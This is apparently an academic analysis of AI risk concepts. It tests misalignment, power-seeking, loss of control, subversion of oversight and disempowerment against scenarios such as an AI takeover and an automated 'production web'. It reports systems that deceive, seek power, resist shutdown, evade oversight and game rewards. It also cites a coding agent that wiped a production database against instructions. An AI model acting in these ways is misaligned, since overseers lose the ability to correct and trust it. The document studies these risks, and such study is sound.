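The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only the board.

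| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Does it need a misaligned system? |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | No |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | No |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | It predicts that misaligned systems will be easier to build |
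| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and do damage of, say, more than $1 trillion. | Yes |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power. | Yes |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | Only because it refers to the loss in premise 5 |

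Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith gave the first a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%, so if the first is true, the other five together have a probability of roughly 8%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate for all six to more than 10%.

The strict production web fits the first two premises, since its firms have strong reasons to automate. The third could also be true if developers had managed the harder task. The fourth is false by stipulation, because no system in the strict version seeks power that its operator didn't intend it to have. The fifth premise is about that same power-seeking, so the argument can't get past the fourth, even though people in the story still lose their power.

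This isn't because Carlsmith had a single dominant machine in mind. He counts the combined effect of many systems and puts less weight than some other writers on one actor taking over the world. His argument could therefore apply to a multipolar catastrophe, as long as faulty objectives caused it.

Other versions of the argument have the same limit. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims about misalignment and power-seeking, but the power-seeking claim covers only systems that are already misaligned. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by Dung. One of its four premises is that people will build misaligned AI because aligning advanced models is extremely difficult.

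### Why power-seeking matters so much

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour narrowly, as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has behaved in an unintended way, but it isn't misaligned, because its objective was the right one. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation.

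Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that should supply electricity to two towns but, because its objectives are faulty, supplies only one during certain storms. People in the other town could suffer badly. The danger would be of a different kind if the system also broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it from the grid.

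Carlsmith's main hypothesis, instrumental convergence, is that advanced systems with faulty objectives will by default tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. In an OpenAI experiment, AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding. This is a simple case, and Carlsmith stresses that the hypothesis is empirical. Training might produce systems that pursue a faulty objective without considering plans that involve seizing power.

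*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* questions the inference from misalignment to disempowerment. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was meant to open chests but learned to collect keys. These agents were misaligned, but we can't infer from their behaviour how much they would value human control. The paper argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger kind of misalignment. For example, a system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal enough to outweigh it.

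Carlsmith worries less about systems that don't seek power, because the damage they can do is limited by the power they already have, and they won't resist losing it. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened everyone. His argument is a serious challenge to the strict production web, because its systems would all stop if their boards asked.

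But their boards keep giving these systems more power, and rivalry may stop the boards from using controls that work. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such rivalry, because misaligned systems would work against correction.

### Where researchers place multi-agent stories

In 2022, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team classified the leading accounts of catastrophe from misaligned AI by technical cause and by the path to disaster. The two causes they considered were specification gaming, in which training rewards behaviour that it shouldn't, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but leads it to competently pursue the wrong thing in new situations. The path could be misaligned power-seeking or the interaction of multiple systems. Their companion survey, *Threat Model Literature Review*, lists Carlsmith's argument and four others as involving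 both causes and leading to disaster through power-seeking.

The team defined the interaction path by complicated interactions among systems that people depend on and can't easily stop or replace, which sounds much like the production web. But in the team's classification, even this path starts from a technical fault. The team said it had not analysed the path much, and it deliberately left out accounts in which the main source of risk is people's poor decisions about how to use AI. Critch's original story could fit, because the firms' opaque objectives are a technical fault, but the strict version doesn't, because the trouble starts with orders that boards give to working systems.

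More recent classifications include it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks by what is mainly responsible for them. Misuse comes from people, misalignment comes from AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and systemic risk comes from interactions within a complex system. It allows for mixtures of these, for instance when systemic pressure makes an individual failure worse. In October 2024, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind also named systemic risk alongside misuse in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*.

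Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish autonomous misalignment from harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They require separate evidence for each step from the first failure to the loss of any way to recover. This is useful for the production web because evidence that firms compete by automating doesn't show that people couldn't reverse the process. Jedlička likewise treats gradual disempowerment as a different class of scenario from sudden takeovers, and he counts Carlsmith's scenario as a sudden takeover.

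A separate category keeps people from overlooking the strict version but does little to explain it. "Systemic" could describe a shortage of drinking water, a stock-market crash or mass unemployment, and each would need a different remedy.

### The two concepts on the five cases

| Case | Misalignment | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | Yes |
| Production web, strict version | No | No |
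| Flash war | Only if a malfunction counts | No |
| Prosperous delegation | No | No |
| Ruling group | Usually no | No |

Misalignment and power-seeking both apply to the takeover and, correctly, do not apply to prosperous delegation. Neither applies to the strict production web, whose systems may acquire land, energy and influence, but only as their boards intend.

Dropping the condition that the power is unintended would extend the concept to the production web, but also to every obedient system that buys a warehouse for its owner, including those in the prosperous delegation case. Carlsmith avoids this by noting that a system with sound objectives will also seek some kinds of power, and that its objectives can specify which kinds are acceptable.

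Whether the flash war counts as a case of misalignment depends on how broadly one defines the term. If any departure from a target set in advance counts, the faulty detector is misaligned because it reported an attack that never happened. On Carlsmith's definition it isn't, because the detector only made a mistake. The broader definition identifies a real fault, but not the policy of automatic retaliation that made that fault fatal.

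In the ruling group case, the systems do what the rulers want. A model could still be misaligned with its developer if the developer's specification forbade it to help with a coup and it helped anyway. The concept of misalignment can therefore help detect some coups, but not those led by developers, who can write the specification to suit their plans.

### Treating the web as an agent

The misaligned system in the production web may be the web itself. Each firm obeys its board, but the network as a whole behaves as though its goal were to produce as much as possible, whatever happens to people. If the network is an agent, one can call it misaligned even when every system inside it is obedient.

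In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch explains how one might define such an agent. A RAAP is a process that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. It could count as an agent running on other agents, its "hosts", if it meets two conditions. First, the boundary between it and its surroundings cuts across its hosts' boundaries, so it includes parts of several hosts. Second, it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one host. The production web seems to qualify, since it includes the trading side of many companies and would continue if one of them closed.

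Critch decided not to use this definition. He thought it might lead to interesting research, but that treating these processes as agents would cause more confusion than it was worth. He wanted people to look for the feedback that keeps a process going, such as competitive pressure, which they can do without attributing a mind or a plan to the process.

Stricter tests of agency support his caution. Carlsmith requires an agent to make and carry out plans, using a model of the world, or to do something close enough that this description predicts its behaviour. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set similar conditions for groups. A group agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on both to bring the world closer to its goals.

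A single automated company could pass these tests. Carlsmith describes replacing a chief executive with several simpler systems. One proposes plans, another forecasts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue the company's long-term earnings, though none does so alone. Carlsmith counts today's corporations as human agents because human abilities limit them and human values guide them, but notes that this would not be true of a fully non-human corporation.

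The web as a whole is less likely to count as an agent. Its firms make forecasts and plans, but nothing in the story makes any for the web. The web does get around obstacles, such as slow banks, but this happens because individual firms look for faster ways to pay and adopt digital currencies. A forest fire also spreads around obstacles, and Carlsmith doesn't count it as an agent.

Group agency is therefore most useful where a group has an operator. When Shen and colleagues' software team loosened its client's limit on misinformation, the team could sensibly be called misaligned even if each coder had done its own part. The concept doesn't help with the strict production web, where each firm is an agent that does what its board intends, but the web itself has no operator whose intentions it could violate. If the web counted as misaligned because it ought to serve humanity and doesn't, today's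 economy would also be a misaligned agent whenever it harms people. That definition would no longer distinguish a catastrophe from ordinary market failures, and it wouldn't help anyone correct a market that no one can retrain.

### Goals that nobody designed

Another approach keeps the focus on individual systems but attributes their faults to competition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems can evolve by natural selection, as living things do. This requires variation among systems, later systems that resemble earlier ones, and differences in how well systems survive and spread. Hendrycks expects all three conditions in a competitive economy, where companies adapt systems to their needs and copy whatever works.

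In Hendrycks's example, some firms tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible firms tell theirs not to get caught. The second group's agents have more options, so they will do better whenever breaking the law is an advantage, even if they rarely break it. Other firms copy them. Over many generations, the most successful agents become "selfish", by which he means that they pursue their own interests with little regard for people. They deceive, seek power and avoid being switched off, although nobody designed them to.

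The number of generations matters more than the number of years. Suppose 1% of agents have weak constraints, and the ratio of weakly to strongly constrained agents rises by 2% each time firms update their agents. The weakly constrained agents will make up half of the total after about 232 updates, because the ratio starts at 1 to 99 and 1.02²³² is roughly 99. That would take more than two centuries with yearly updates, but about four and a half years with weekly ones. This example uses invented figures and assumes that the 2% rise stays constant and nobody intervenes.

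Selection could help explain how the objectives of Critch's firms become incompatible with human survival. Selection also means that a careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because agents from less careful developers may replace its own.

But once selection produces agents that deceive their owners, the systems are no longer obedient. Hendrycks's argument therefore supports the view that the strict version is unstable and would turn into ordinary misalignment. It doesn't extend the concept to obedient systems.

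Hendrycks's own example, however, begins with a firm instructing its agents not to get caught, so an agent that follows the instruction is doing what its operator wants. A ruthless order spreads first, and the agents could remain perfectly obedient while it does. Calling them "selfish" at this stage obscures the role of the people who gave the order and would lead an inspector to examine the model when the problem is in its instructions.

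Owners also influence which agents survive. They have good reason to get rid of an agent that steals from them or refuses to stop, and Carlsmith thinks training will probably select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe. Competition should therefore favour disobedience mainly when owners can't see it or when they profit from it. But an owner may be happy to keep an agent that harms outsiders.

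### Judging by the result

The simplest way to make misalignment cover the production web is to judge it by the outcome. By that test, if people die and nobody wanted them to, the systems that contributed were misaligned. Carlsmith briefly considers something similar when he suggests that, if necessary, one could stop talking about alignment and discuss catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. But he notes that this leaves open why anyone should expect such behaviour.

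Großmann argues that harm from an AI system does not show that the system is misaligned. An aligned system can cause harm by accident or because of outside events, and a misaligned system may cause none. People can also call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards, because nobody can observe intentions directly and "unintended" could mean contrary to an instruction, a broader goal or an expected consequence. Misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that no test of the system could disprove.

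One of Großmann's examples is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers might have been delighted. But if transformers caused severe harm to society decades later, the original system would count as misaligned under an outcome-based definition, even though what it did and what people knew at the time would be the same. Großmann compares this with the law of negligence, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. He argues that alignment also needs a target set in advance.

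His objection seems right, and the five cases show a practical reason for it. The early production web looks much like prosperous delegation, so a definition based on results wouldn't distinguish them while people still had time to act, only after the harm had become visible. Nor would it classify the ruling group case consistently, because only the rulers are pleased with the result.

A more careful version could survive the objection. It would set a target in advance that forbids a system from helping with serious harm it foresees, much like the moral limits that Gabriel favours. By that standard, a system that warns its board of such harm and then obeys is misaligned, and inspectors could test for this before any catastrophe.

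But this gives up intention as the target and would be hard to apply. Each firm adds only a little to the danger, and its refusal may achieve nothing if its rivals continue. A strict rule would forbid many ordinary business decisions, while a lenient one would allow every firm to add its small share. Großmann adds that judging consequences requires an accurate model of the world, which systems may not have. The moral target would also miss a web whose systems honestly failed to foresee the damage.

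### The case for narrow definitions

An important advantage of the narrow concepts is that they identify a cause engineers can work on. A developer can test whether a model lies to its operator or resists correction and then change its training, but retraining a model doesn't stop two countries from competing. *Threat Model Literature Review* judged each account partly by whether it would help researchers choose alignment projects, and for that purpose it was reasonable to leave out bad decisions by people.

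Strict obedience may also be rare. Christiano objected that the firms in Critch's story lack it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face certainly lacked it. In a footnote, Carlsmith disagrees with Critch about where to focus. He says he would feel substantially better about the future if people solved the problem of aligning one system with its designers, although he doesn't argue the point there.

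Großmann accepts that alignment research is useful but doubts that it can offer a general guarantee. He cites proofs that no procedure can check every possible program for properties such as alignment, though restricted systems and narrow tasks may be easier to check. He also argues that alignment doesn't carry over from parts to wholes, so people have to establish it again for groups of systems and for the institutions that use them. The experiments he cites for this are suggestive, but as he acknowledges, none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

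The rarity of strict obedience is also a weaker defence than it seems. Suppose that 1% of the systems in a production web disobey their operators in minor ways. The strict version no longer describes this world, and a search for misalignment would find many cases. But if the boards are giving dangerous orders because of their rivals, fixing that 1% would not save anyone. The test of whether misalignment caused the catastrophe is whether it would still have happened if those systems had obeyed. Engineers working on alignment are working on the right problem if obedience would have prevented the catastrophe. Otherwise, the faults they find are real but have little to do with the outcome.

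Carlsmith's probability estimate of 5%, later more than 10%, covers only catastrophes in which all six of his premises are true. *Threat Model Literature Review* treats the original 5% as a lower bound, because other scenarios could violate a premise and still end in catastrophe. One such scenario is a world of obedient firms whose owners can't stop competing, so even a complete solution to the problem Carlsmith describes would leave the probability of that scenario unknown.

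## Loss of control and subversion of oversight as risk concepts

In a world of obedient firms, people could be unable to stop what the firms are doing even if there is no faulty goal to correct. "Loss of control" seems a natural name for this problem because it describes what people can no longer do and leaves the cause open, but the official definitions are narrower. They mostly concern particular AI systems, and some apply only if a system escapes the people in charge of it.

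### Three definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, defines loss of control as a situation where "one or more" general-purpose systems run "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition includes cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. The 2025 edition's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", left open whether such cases would count.

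"One or more" systems outside anyone's control could mean either that each system has escaped everyone's control or that someone controls each system but nobody controls them together. The rest of the discussion fits only the first reading. It lists three conditions for such a scenario: systems with the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The systems in the strict production web have no such propensity. The discussion does mention competition, but as a reason companies might spend less on safeguards or give a system too much access.

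The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers only the most advanced models. It defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". This definition requires neither evasion nor lasting damage. The Code lists misalignment, deception, power-seeking and self-replication among the possible sources of these risks, and nearly all the sources it lists are properties or acts of a model.

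California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the developers of the largest models, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one type of critical safety incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

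| Text | What people lose control of | Must a system evade them? | Must the loss be hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | One or more systems | Not by the definition, but the discussion assumes that systems undermine oversight | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | A model | No | No |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | A frontier model | Yes, in the clause on control | No |
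| SB 53, critical safety incident | A frontier model | Unclear, since the law does not define the phrase | No, but someone must die or suffer injury |

These differences affect which incidents count as loss of control today. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database against explicit instructions. They think this would count under the EU Code but not under the 2025 Safety Report, because people easily regained control.

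Stix and colleagues found no common definition of loss of control, in AI or elsewhere. For a car, it can mean a skid, and for an aircraft, a departure from its flight path. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and kept the 12 whose damage they could express in money. They left out human disempowerment because its nature was too uncertain for this method. The method therefore favours disasters with a clear end point. Extinction is easy to price, as they acknowledge, but the cost of an economy that slowly stops serving people is much harder to estimate.

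### Controlling each system and controlling all of them

Every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of every child. A similar distinction applies to control. Let C(p, s) mean that a person or institution p can direct, correct or stop an AI system s. If somebody controls each system, then

∀s ∃p C(p, s)

This says that for every system there is someone who controls it. If somebody controls all the systems, then

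∃p ∀s C(p, s)

Even if every system has a controller, it does not follow that the same controller controls them all, because each system could have a different one.

Suppose ten firms run obedient AI systems, and each firm supplies a tenth of a market and can raise its output by up to a quarter. If one board decides that the industry has become dangerous and switches off its firm's system, the other nine firms make up the lost output by each producing a ninth more. If two boards switch off their systems, the remaining eight firms can still supply the whole market by working at their limit. If a third board does the same, output falls to 87.5% of its former level until the other seven firms build new plants.

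Each of the ten boards can shut down its own systems, and no system resists. But even a board that is willing to sacrifice its own company cannot stop the industry. This differs from the earlier game about human review, where a board had a selfish reason to do what its rivals did.

The ten boards together hold all ten switches, but they control the whole only if they can act as one. A joint shutdown raises the same enforcement problems as a contract to keep human review, and if the firms are in rival countries, there may be no body that can switch off all ten.

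If all ten firms rent the same model from one developer, which runs it on its own computers, that developer could halt them all at once. The boards might get round this by changing supplier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, so a firm that moved to one would lose at most about a year's progress. A shared off switch is therefore most useful where no good substitute exists, and it gives whoever controls it a great deal of power.

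Control over the whole system also depends on how much harm using it would do. A government that can't correct any of the AI systems in its data centres might still be able to cut the electricity to all of them, but few governments would do so if those systems ran the food supply. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. They treat control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines. The people responsible need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping it.

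A reasonable definition is that a person or institution controls the whole if they can redirect or stop the systems' combined activity with bearable losses. "Bearable" is vague, but so is "extremely costly" in the Safety Report, and some such word seems unavoidable. Even in the best ending that Critch and Russell imagined, shutting down the production web causes decades of hardship, so it would be odd to say that people had been in control all along.

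### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 Safety Report described a form of loss of control that doesn't require an AI system to escape. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises the report's two categories. In passive loss of control, competition or trust leads people to delegate important decisions, which become too complex or opaque to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight.

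*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario of passive loss of control. Companies let AI systems run projects, then departments, then supply chains that nobody could manage by hand. People lose the skills to take over again, and a country that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger its security. This happens through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". The passage introduces loss of control as losing control of "an AI system itself", but people in the scenario lose control of their economy and their defence.

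Passive loss fits much of Critch's original story, in which the boards cannot tell what their companies are really doing. It fits the strict version less well, because the boards there get honest explanations and understand the danger, but switching off one firm changes nothing. Passive loss doesn't require evasion, but it still describes people who can no longer follow the decisions they delegated, so it doesn't cover people who can follow those decisions but lack the power to stop them.

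The 2026 Safety Report keeps the distinction but moves passive loss to a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy. That section mostly concerns individuals. In one clinical study, doctors working without AI were about 6% worse at detecting tumours after several months of exposure to AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings suggest that oversight can weaken without anything resisting it. But a doctor can practise again, and neither study shows what happens when a whole industry can't slow down. It's therefore possible that neither the section on loss of control nor the one on human autonomy covers a production web of obedient firms.

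*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* also leaves passive loss aside. It concentrates on systems that seek power because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. This is true, but a system that never resists can also be very hard to recover from if nobody can manage without it.

### A gradual pathway

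*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) goes further than the idea of passive loss by describing risks partly by the number of agents involved. It compares six risks along seven dimensions. Sudden loss of control involves one competent AI agent whose actions lead directly to the disaster. Gradual loss of control involves many agents, is unintended, and has no single defining event.

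Chin also calls the gradual kind non-linear, meaning that feedback and interactions matter more than any one step. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that a complex, tightly connected system can fail even if its parts appear to work as intended. This idea fits the strict production web more closely than passive loss does, because it allows for a catastrophe in which no part is broken.

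The pathway begins with AI systems that have general capabilities. These systems displace human labour, and people then lose their autonomy. In the accompanying flowchart, people without jobs can no longer pay for what they need to survive. Chin points out that intervening at the start is hard because general capability is what people want from AI. Most measures would have to come later, in how society adopts the systems and how it meets the needs of those who lose work.

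Strangely, none of the steps in the pathway includes a loss of control. Nobody tries to stop the process and fails. Displaced labour alone doesn't establish that anyone has lost control, because people could lose their jobs but live well on public payments and keep the power to reverse the change, as in the case of prosperous delegation. Chin describes the reach of the harm as "internalized", meaning it falls mainly on those directly involved. That seems wrong for the production web, which would also ruin people who never worked for the firms or bought anything from them.

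Chin's historical comparison is the flash crash of 2010. The timing interests him because the crash took minutes, but the move to automated trading had taken years. It's a good example of slow adoption making a sudden failure possible. But a stock exchange can halt trading for all its members at once, and the production web has no equivalent. Chin presents his pathway as one scenario among many and does not estimate its probability.

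Unlike the other approaches, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) focuses on people's control of the human systems they depend on, and more on what people cannot do than on what AI can. People could lose control of courts swamped with fake evidence, or of research journals swamped with fake submissions, without any AI system gaining control of either.

For the production web, this means checking whether people can still control the supply of food, water and money, regardless of whether each AI system involved has an owner who can switch it off. This approach closes the logical gap but is somewhat less precise. People can also lose control of a water supply through drought or corruption, so an investigator would have to show separately how much AI contributed. The investigator would also have to specify which people must have control, since a small group might have it while everyone else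 does not.

### Why subversion needs a subverter

Subversion of oversight is a narrower concept than loss of control. It applies only when an AI system acts to defeat the people or procedures meant to check it. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Stix and colleagues quote a US bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal whose definition of loss of control includes a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms".

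Oversight also fails in the production web, but for other reasons. Regulators lose their paper trail as a side effect of the firms' search for faster payments, even if no firm wants the audits to fail, and in version 1c countries relax their own rules to keep business.

Volume alone can have this effect. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors who can each check five contracts a day. If firms sign 200 contracts a day, the inspectors can check half of them. If firms sign 100,000, the inspectors can check only one in a thousand, even though every contract is honest, every record is complete and nobody has subverted oversight.

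One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the regulator gets software that reads the digital currency as easily as the old bank statements. A firm that cared only about speed would carry on as before, while one that wanted to avoid inspection would look for another way to hide its payments. In practice the motive would be hard to establish, because a firm might adopt the currency for speed and also be glad of the privacy.

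The Safety Report allows that a person might instruct an AI system to undermine human control. If a board orders its system to hide payments from the authorities, the system undermines oversight by obeying. SB 53's clause on deception would not apply, because it covers only deception of the developer. The remedy would also be different, since retraining the system to be more faithful to its board would not help the regulator.

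AI developers face a milder version of the same problem. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that leading companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and warns that people may struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight. The overseeing models could all be doing their job honestly, but people would no longer be able to know that.

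### The five cases

| Case | Loss of control of a system | Loss of control of the whole | Subversion of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production web, strict version | No | Yes, by the end | No |
| Flash war | Arguably | Yes, while it lasts | No |
| Prosperous delegation | No | No | No |
| Ruling group | No | No | Not by a system acting on its own |

The takeover satisfies every definition, including the most demanding ones. The system conceals its goals, defeats its overseers and cannot be recovered.

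In the strict production web, every board can direct, correct and stop its own system throughout, so neither the EU definition nor SB 53's clause on evasion applies. Control of the whole is lost at some point between the first automated firms, which a government could still regulate, and the last stage, when nobody can close the plants without cutting people off from basic necessities. The concept is too imprecise to identify that point, which is a real weakness for anyone who wants a warning, though the loss would probably be gradual.

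Whether the flash war counts as loss of control depends more on the wording of the definition. Country A could not "reliably direct" a detector that reported an attack that never happened, so the EU definition might apply. The cause also fits Stix and colleagues' argument that ordinary malfunctions could lead to loss of control even if people solved the alignment problem. In the companion version, the people between the detector and the weapons had a workable means of stopping, since they could have refused to fire, but they lacked the accurate information that Sienicki and Sienicki consider necessary for control.

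SB 53 might cover the fully automatic version under a different clause. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a person did it, whether or not the system evades control. However, the law exempts the lawful activity of the federal government, which is the body most likely to run such a weapon in the United States.

Prosperous delegation is a useful test of the broader definitions. If passive loss of control meant only that people had delegated a great deal, this case would wrongly count as an example. The 2025 definition avoids this error by requiring that oversight and intervention have become impractical or impossible.

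In the ruling group case, somebody controls each system and the same few people control all of them. Both logical statements are true, but neither captures the problem. "Outside of anyone's control" is false if even one dictator is in control, and the EU definition refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. The rulers may use AI to get around courts and parliaments, but the systems are still following orders. The EU Code mentions risks from concentration of power in a separate list that developers consult when they identify risks. This case fits better there than in a definition of loss of control.

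### What model-level rules leave out

A legal definition affects what companies have to test and report. Developers who sign the EU Code assess their own models before release. A model that follows instructions and accepts correction should do well on a test for loss of control, so in the strict production web, every developer could truthfully report that its model had passed.

The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes collusion, conflict and poor coordination with other AI systems, as well as interactions between them. The Future of Life Institute's copy also shows that developers should consider risks to society as a whole. But each developer looks at the risks that could come from its own model. Under the chapter, no developer has to add up all developers' contributions to risk, and none would have the data to do it.

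Incident reports have a similar limit. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must arise from a single incident. Suppose 1,000 automated firms each cause $5 million of damage to farmland and wells over several years. The total is $5 billion, five times the law's threshold, but each firm's share is only 0.5% of the threshold. The EU Code requires developers to report serious harm to health, property or the environment when they suspect a causal link to their model. Those reports could cover some of the damage, but a developer might never learn about a well that ran dry because of purchases by hundreds of companies.

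From 2027, California's emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These could reveal patterns across companies, but only among events that already met the definition. A regulator interested in the whole would need different information:

- how many firms in an industry could run without their AI systems, and for how long
- whether rivals would replace the output of a firm that stopped
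- how many essential services depend on the same model
- who could order all the systems in an industry to stop, and whether anyone has rehearsed it

None of this requires a model to misbehave, so a test for evasion would not detect it. The law's scope is also unlikely to widen by itself. According to AGORA's text of the law, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident".

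### Why regulators may still prefer them

A regulator can test a model by telling it to stop, or by changing its instructions halfway through a task, and seeing how it responds. It can't test an economy in the same way, because it would have to shut the economy down to find out whether a shutdown is possible.

Model-level rules also make clear who has to act. The chairs who led drafting of the EU chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such a deadline is reasonable because the developer can investigate and change its own model. But the developer has no authority to stop a whole industry, so it would make little sense to hold it responsible for one.

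A narrow definition also reduces false alarms. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition because that definition limits emergency planning to catastrophic cases, which need a more urgent response than other failures. If every business's heavy reliance on software counted as a loss of control, officials would soon ignore the reports. Stix and colleagues similarly worry about "crying wolf".

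These are good reasons to keep the model-level rules, but they don't show that the system as a whole can't be examined. Financial regulators already use scenarios and banks' own accounts to test how groups of banks would cope with the same crisis. A government could do something similar for automated industries, or switch off the AI systems in one port for a day and see how much cargo still moves. Such exercises would be expensive, miss many of the ways firms depend on one another, and cover only the industries within one country's reach.

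Chin similarly considers rules for model developers necessary but insufficient, because many of the risks lie outside the developers' control. The duty to address those risks would have to fall on someone with authority over many firms, which in most industries means a government.

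## Disempowerment as a risk concept

To regulate a whole industry of obedient firms, a government needs a description of the harm that doesn't depend on finding a faulty model. Disempowerment offers one because it concerns what people can no longer do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term for people who are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This definition doesn't mention AI, so it can apply whether people lost their influence to a rogue machine, a dictator or a market.

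### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but they influence a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich.

Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 units of spending in an economy, and automated firms that buy from one another direct the other 10. The economy then grows to 10,000 units, of which people direct 500. People can spend over five times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 5%, so their disempowerment is relative. Now suppose the firms' demand for land and energy has also made food and housing ten times as expensive. If people spent all 500 units on food and housing, they could buy only what 50 units used to buy. Kulveit and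 colleagues describe a similar combination, in which entertainment is abundant but necessities are hard to afford.

They apply the same two degrees to culture and politics. Their example of relative cultural disempowerment is many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools for making and sharing their art than ever before but are marginal within modern states. In politics, relative disempowerment could mean that crime falls and public services improve while citizens have less and less effect on what the government does. When disempowerment is absolute, people can no longer understand the culture around them or benefit from it, and the state treats them as a nuisance to manage.

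Kulveit and colleagues also count people as absolutely disempowered when they have food and shelter but no part in economic decisions, and compare them to cattle on an industrial farm. A well-fed population could therefore fall under either degree of disempowerment. It would be clearer to record separately how well people live and how much they can decide.

### The same word in Carlsmith's argument

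Carlsmith uses "disempowerment" for the result of misaligned power-seeking. He compares humanity's possible position to that of chimpanzees today, which are powerless relative to humans even though no single person or government rules the world. People could likewise be powerless among many competing AI systems.

This end state is much like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but Carlsmith is concerned only with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people after escaping their control. He doesn't assume that it is always good for people to keep power. The strict production web falls outside his concern because no system in it escapes.

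Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, accept that society can drift away from human interests even when every AI system follows the goals it was given. They quote Critch and Russell's summary of the production web as a match for their own scenario. Their concept covers the strict version because it depends only on what people have lost, so an investigator can apply it without first finding a culprit.

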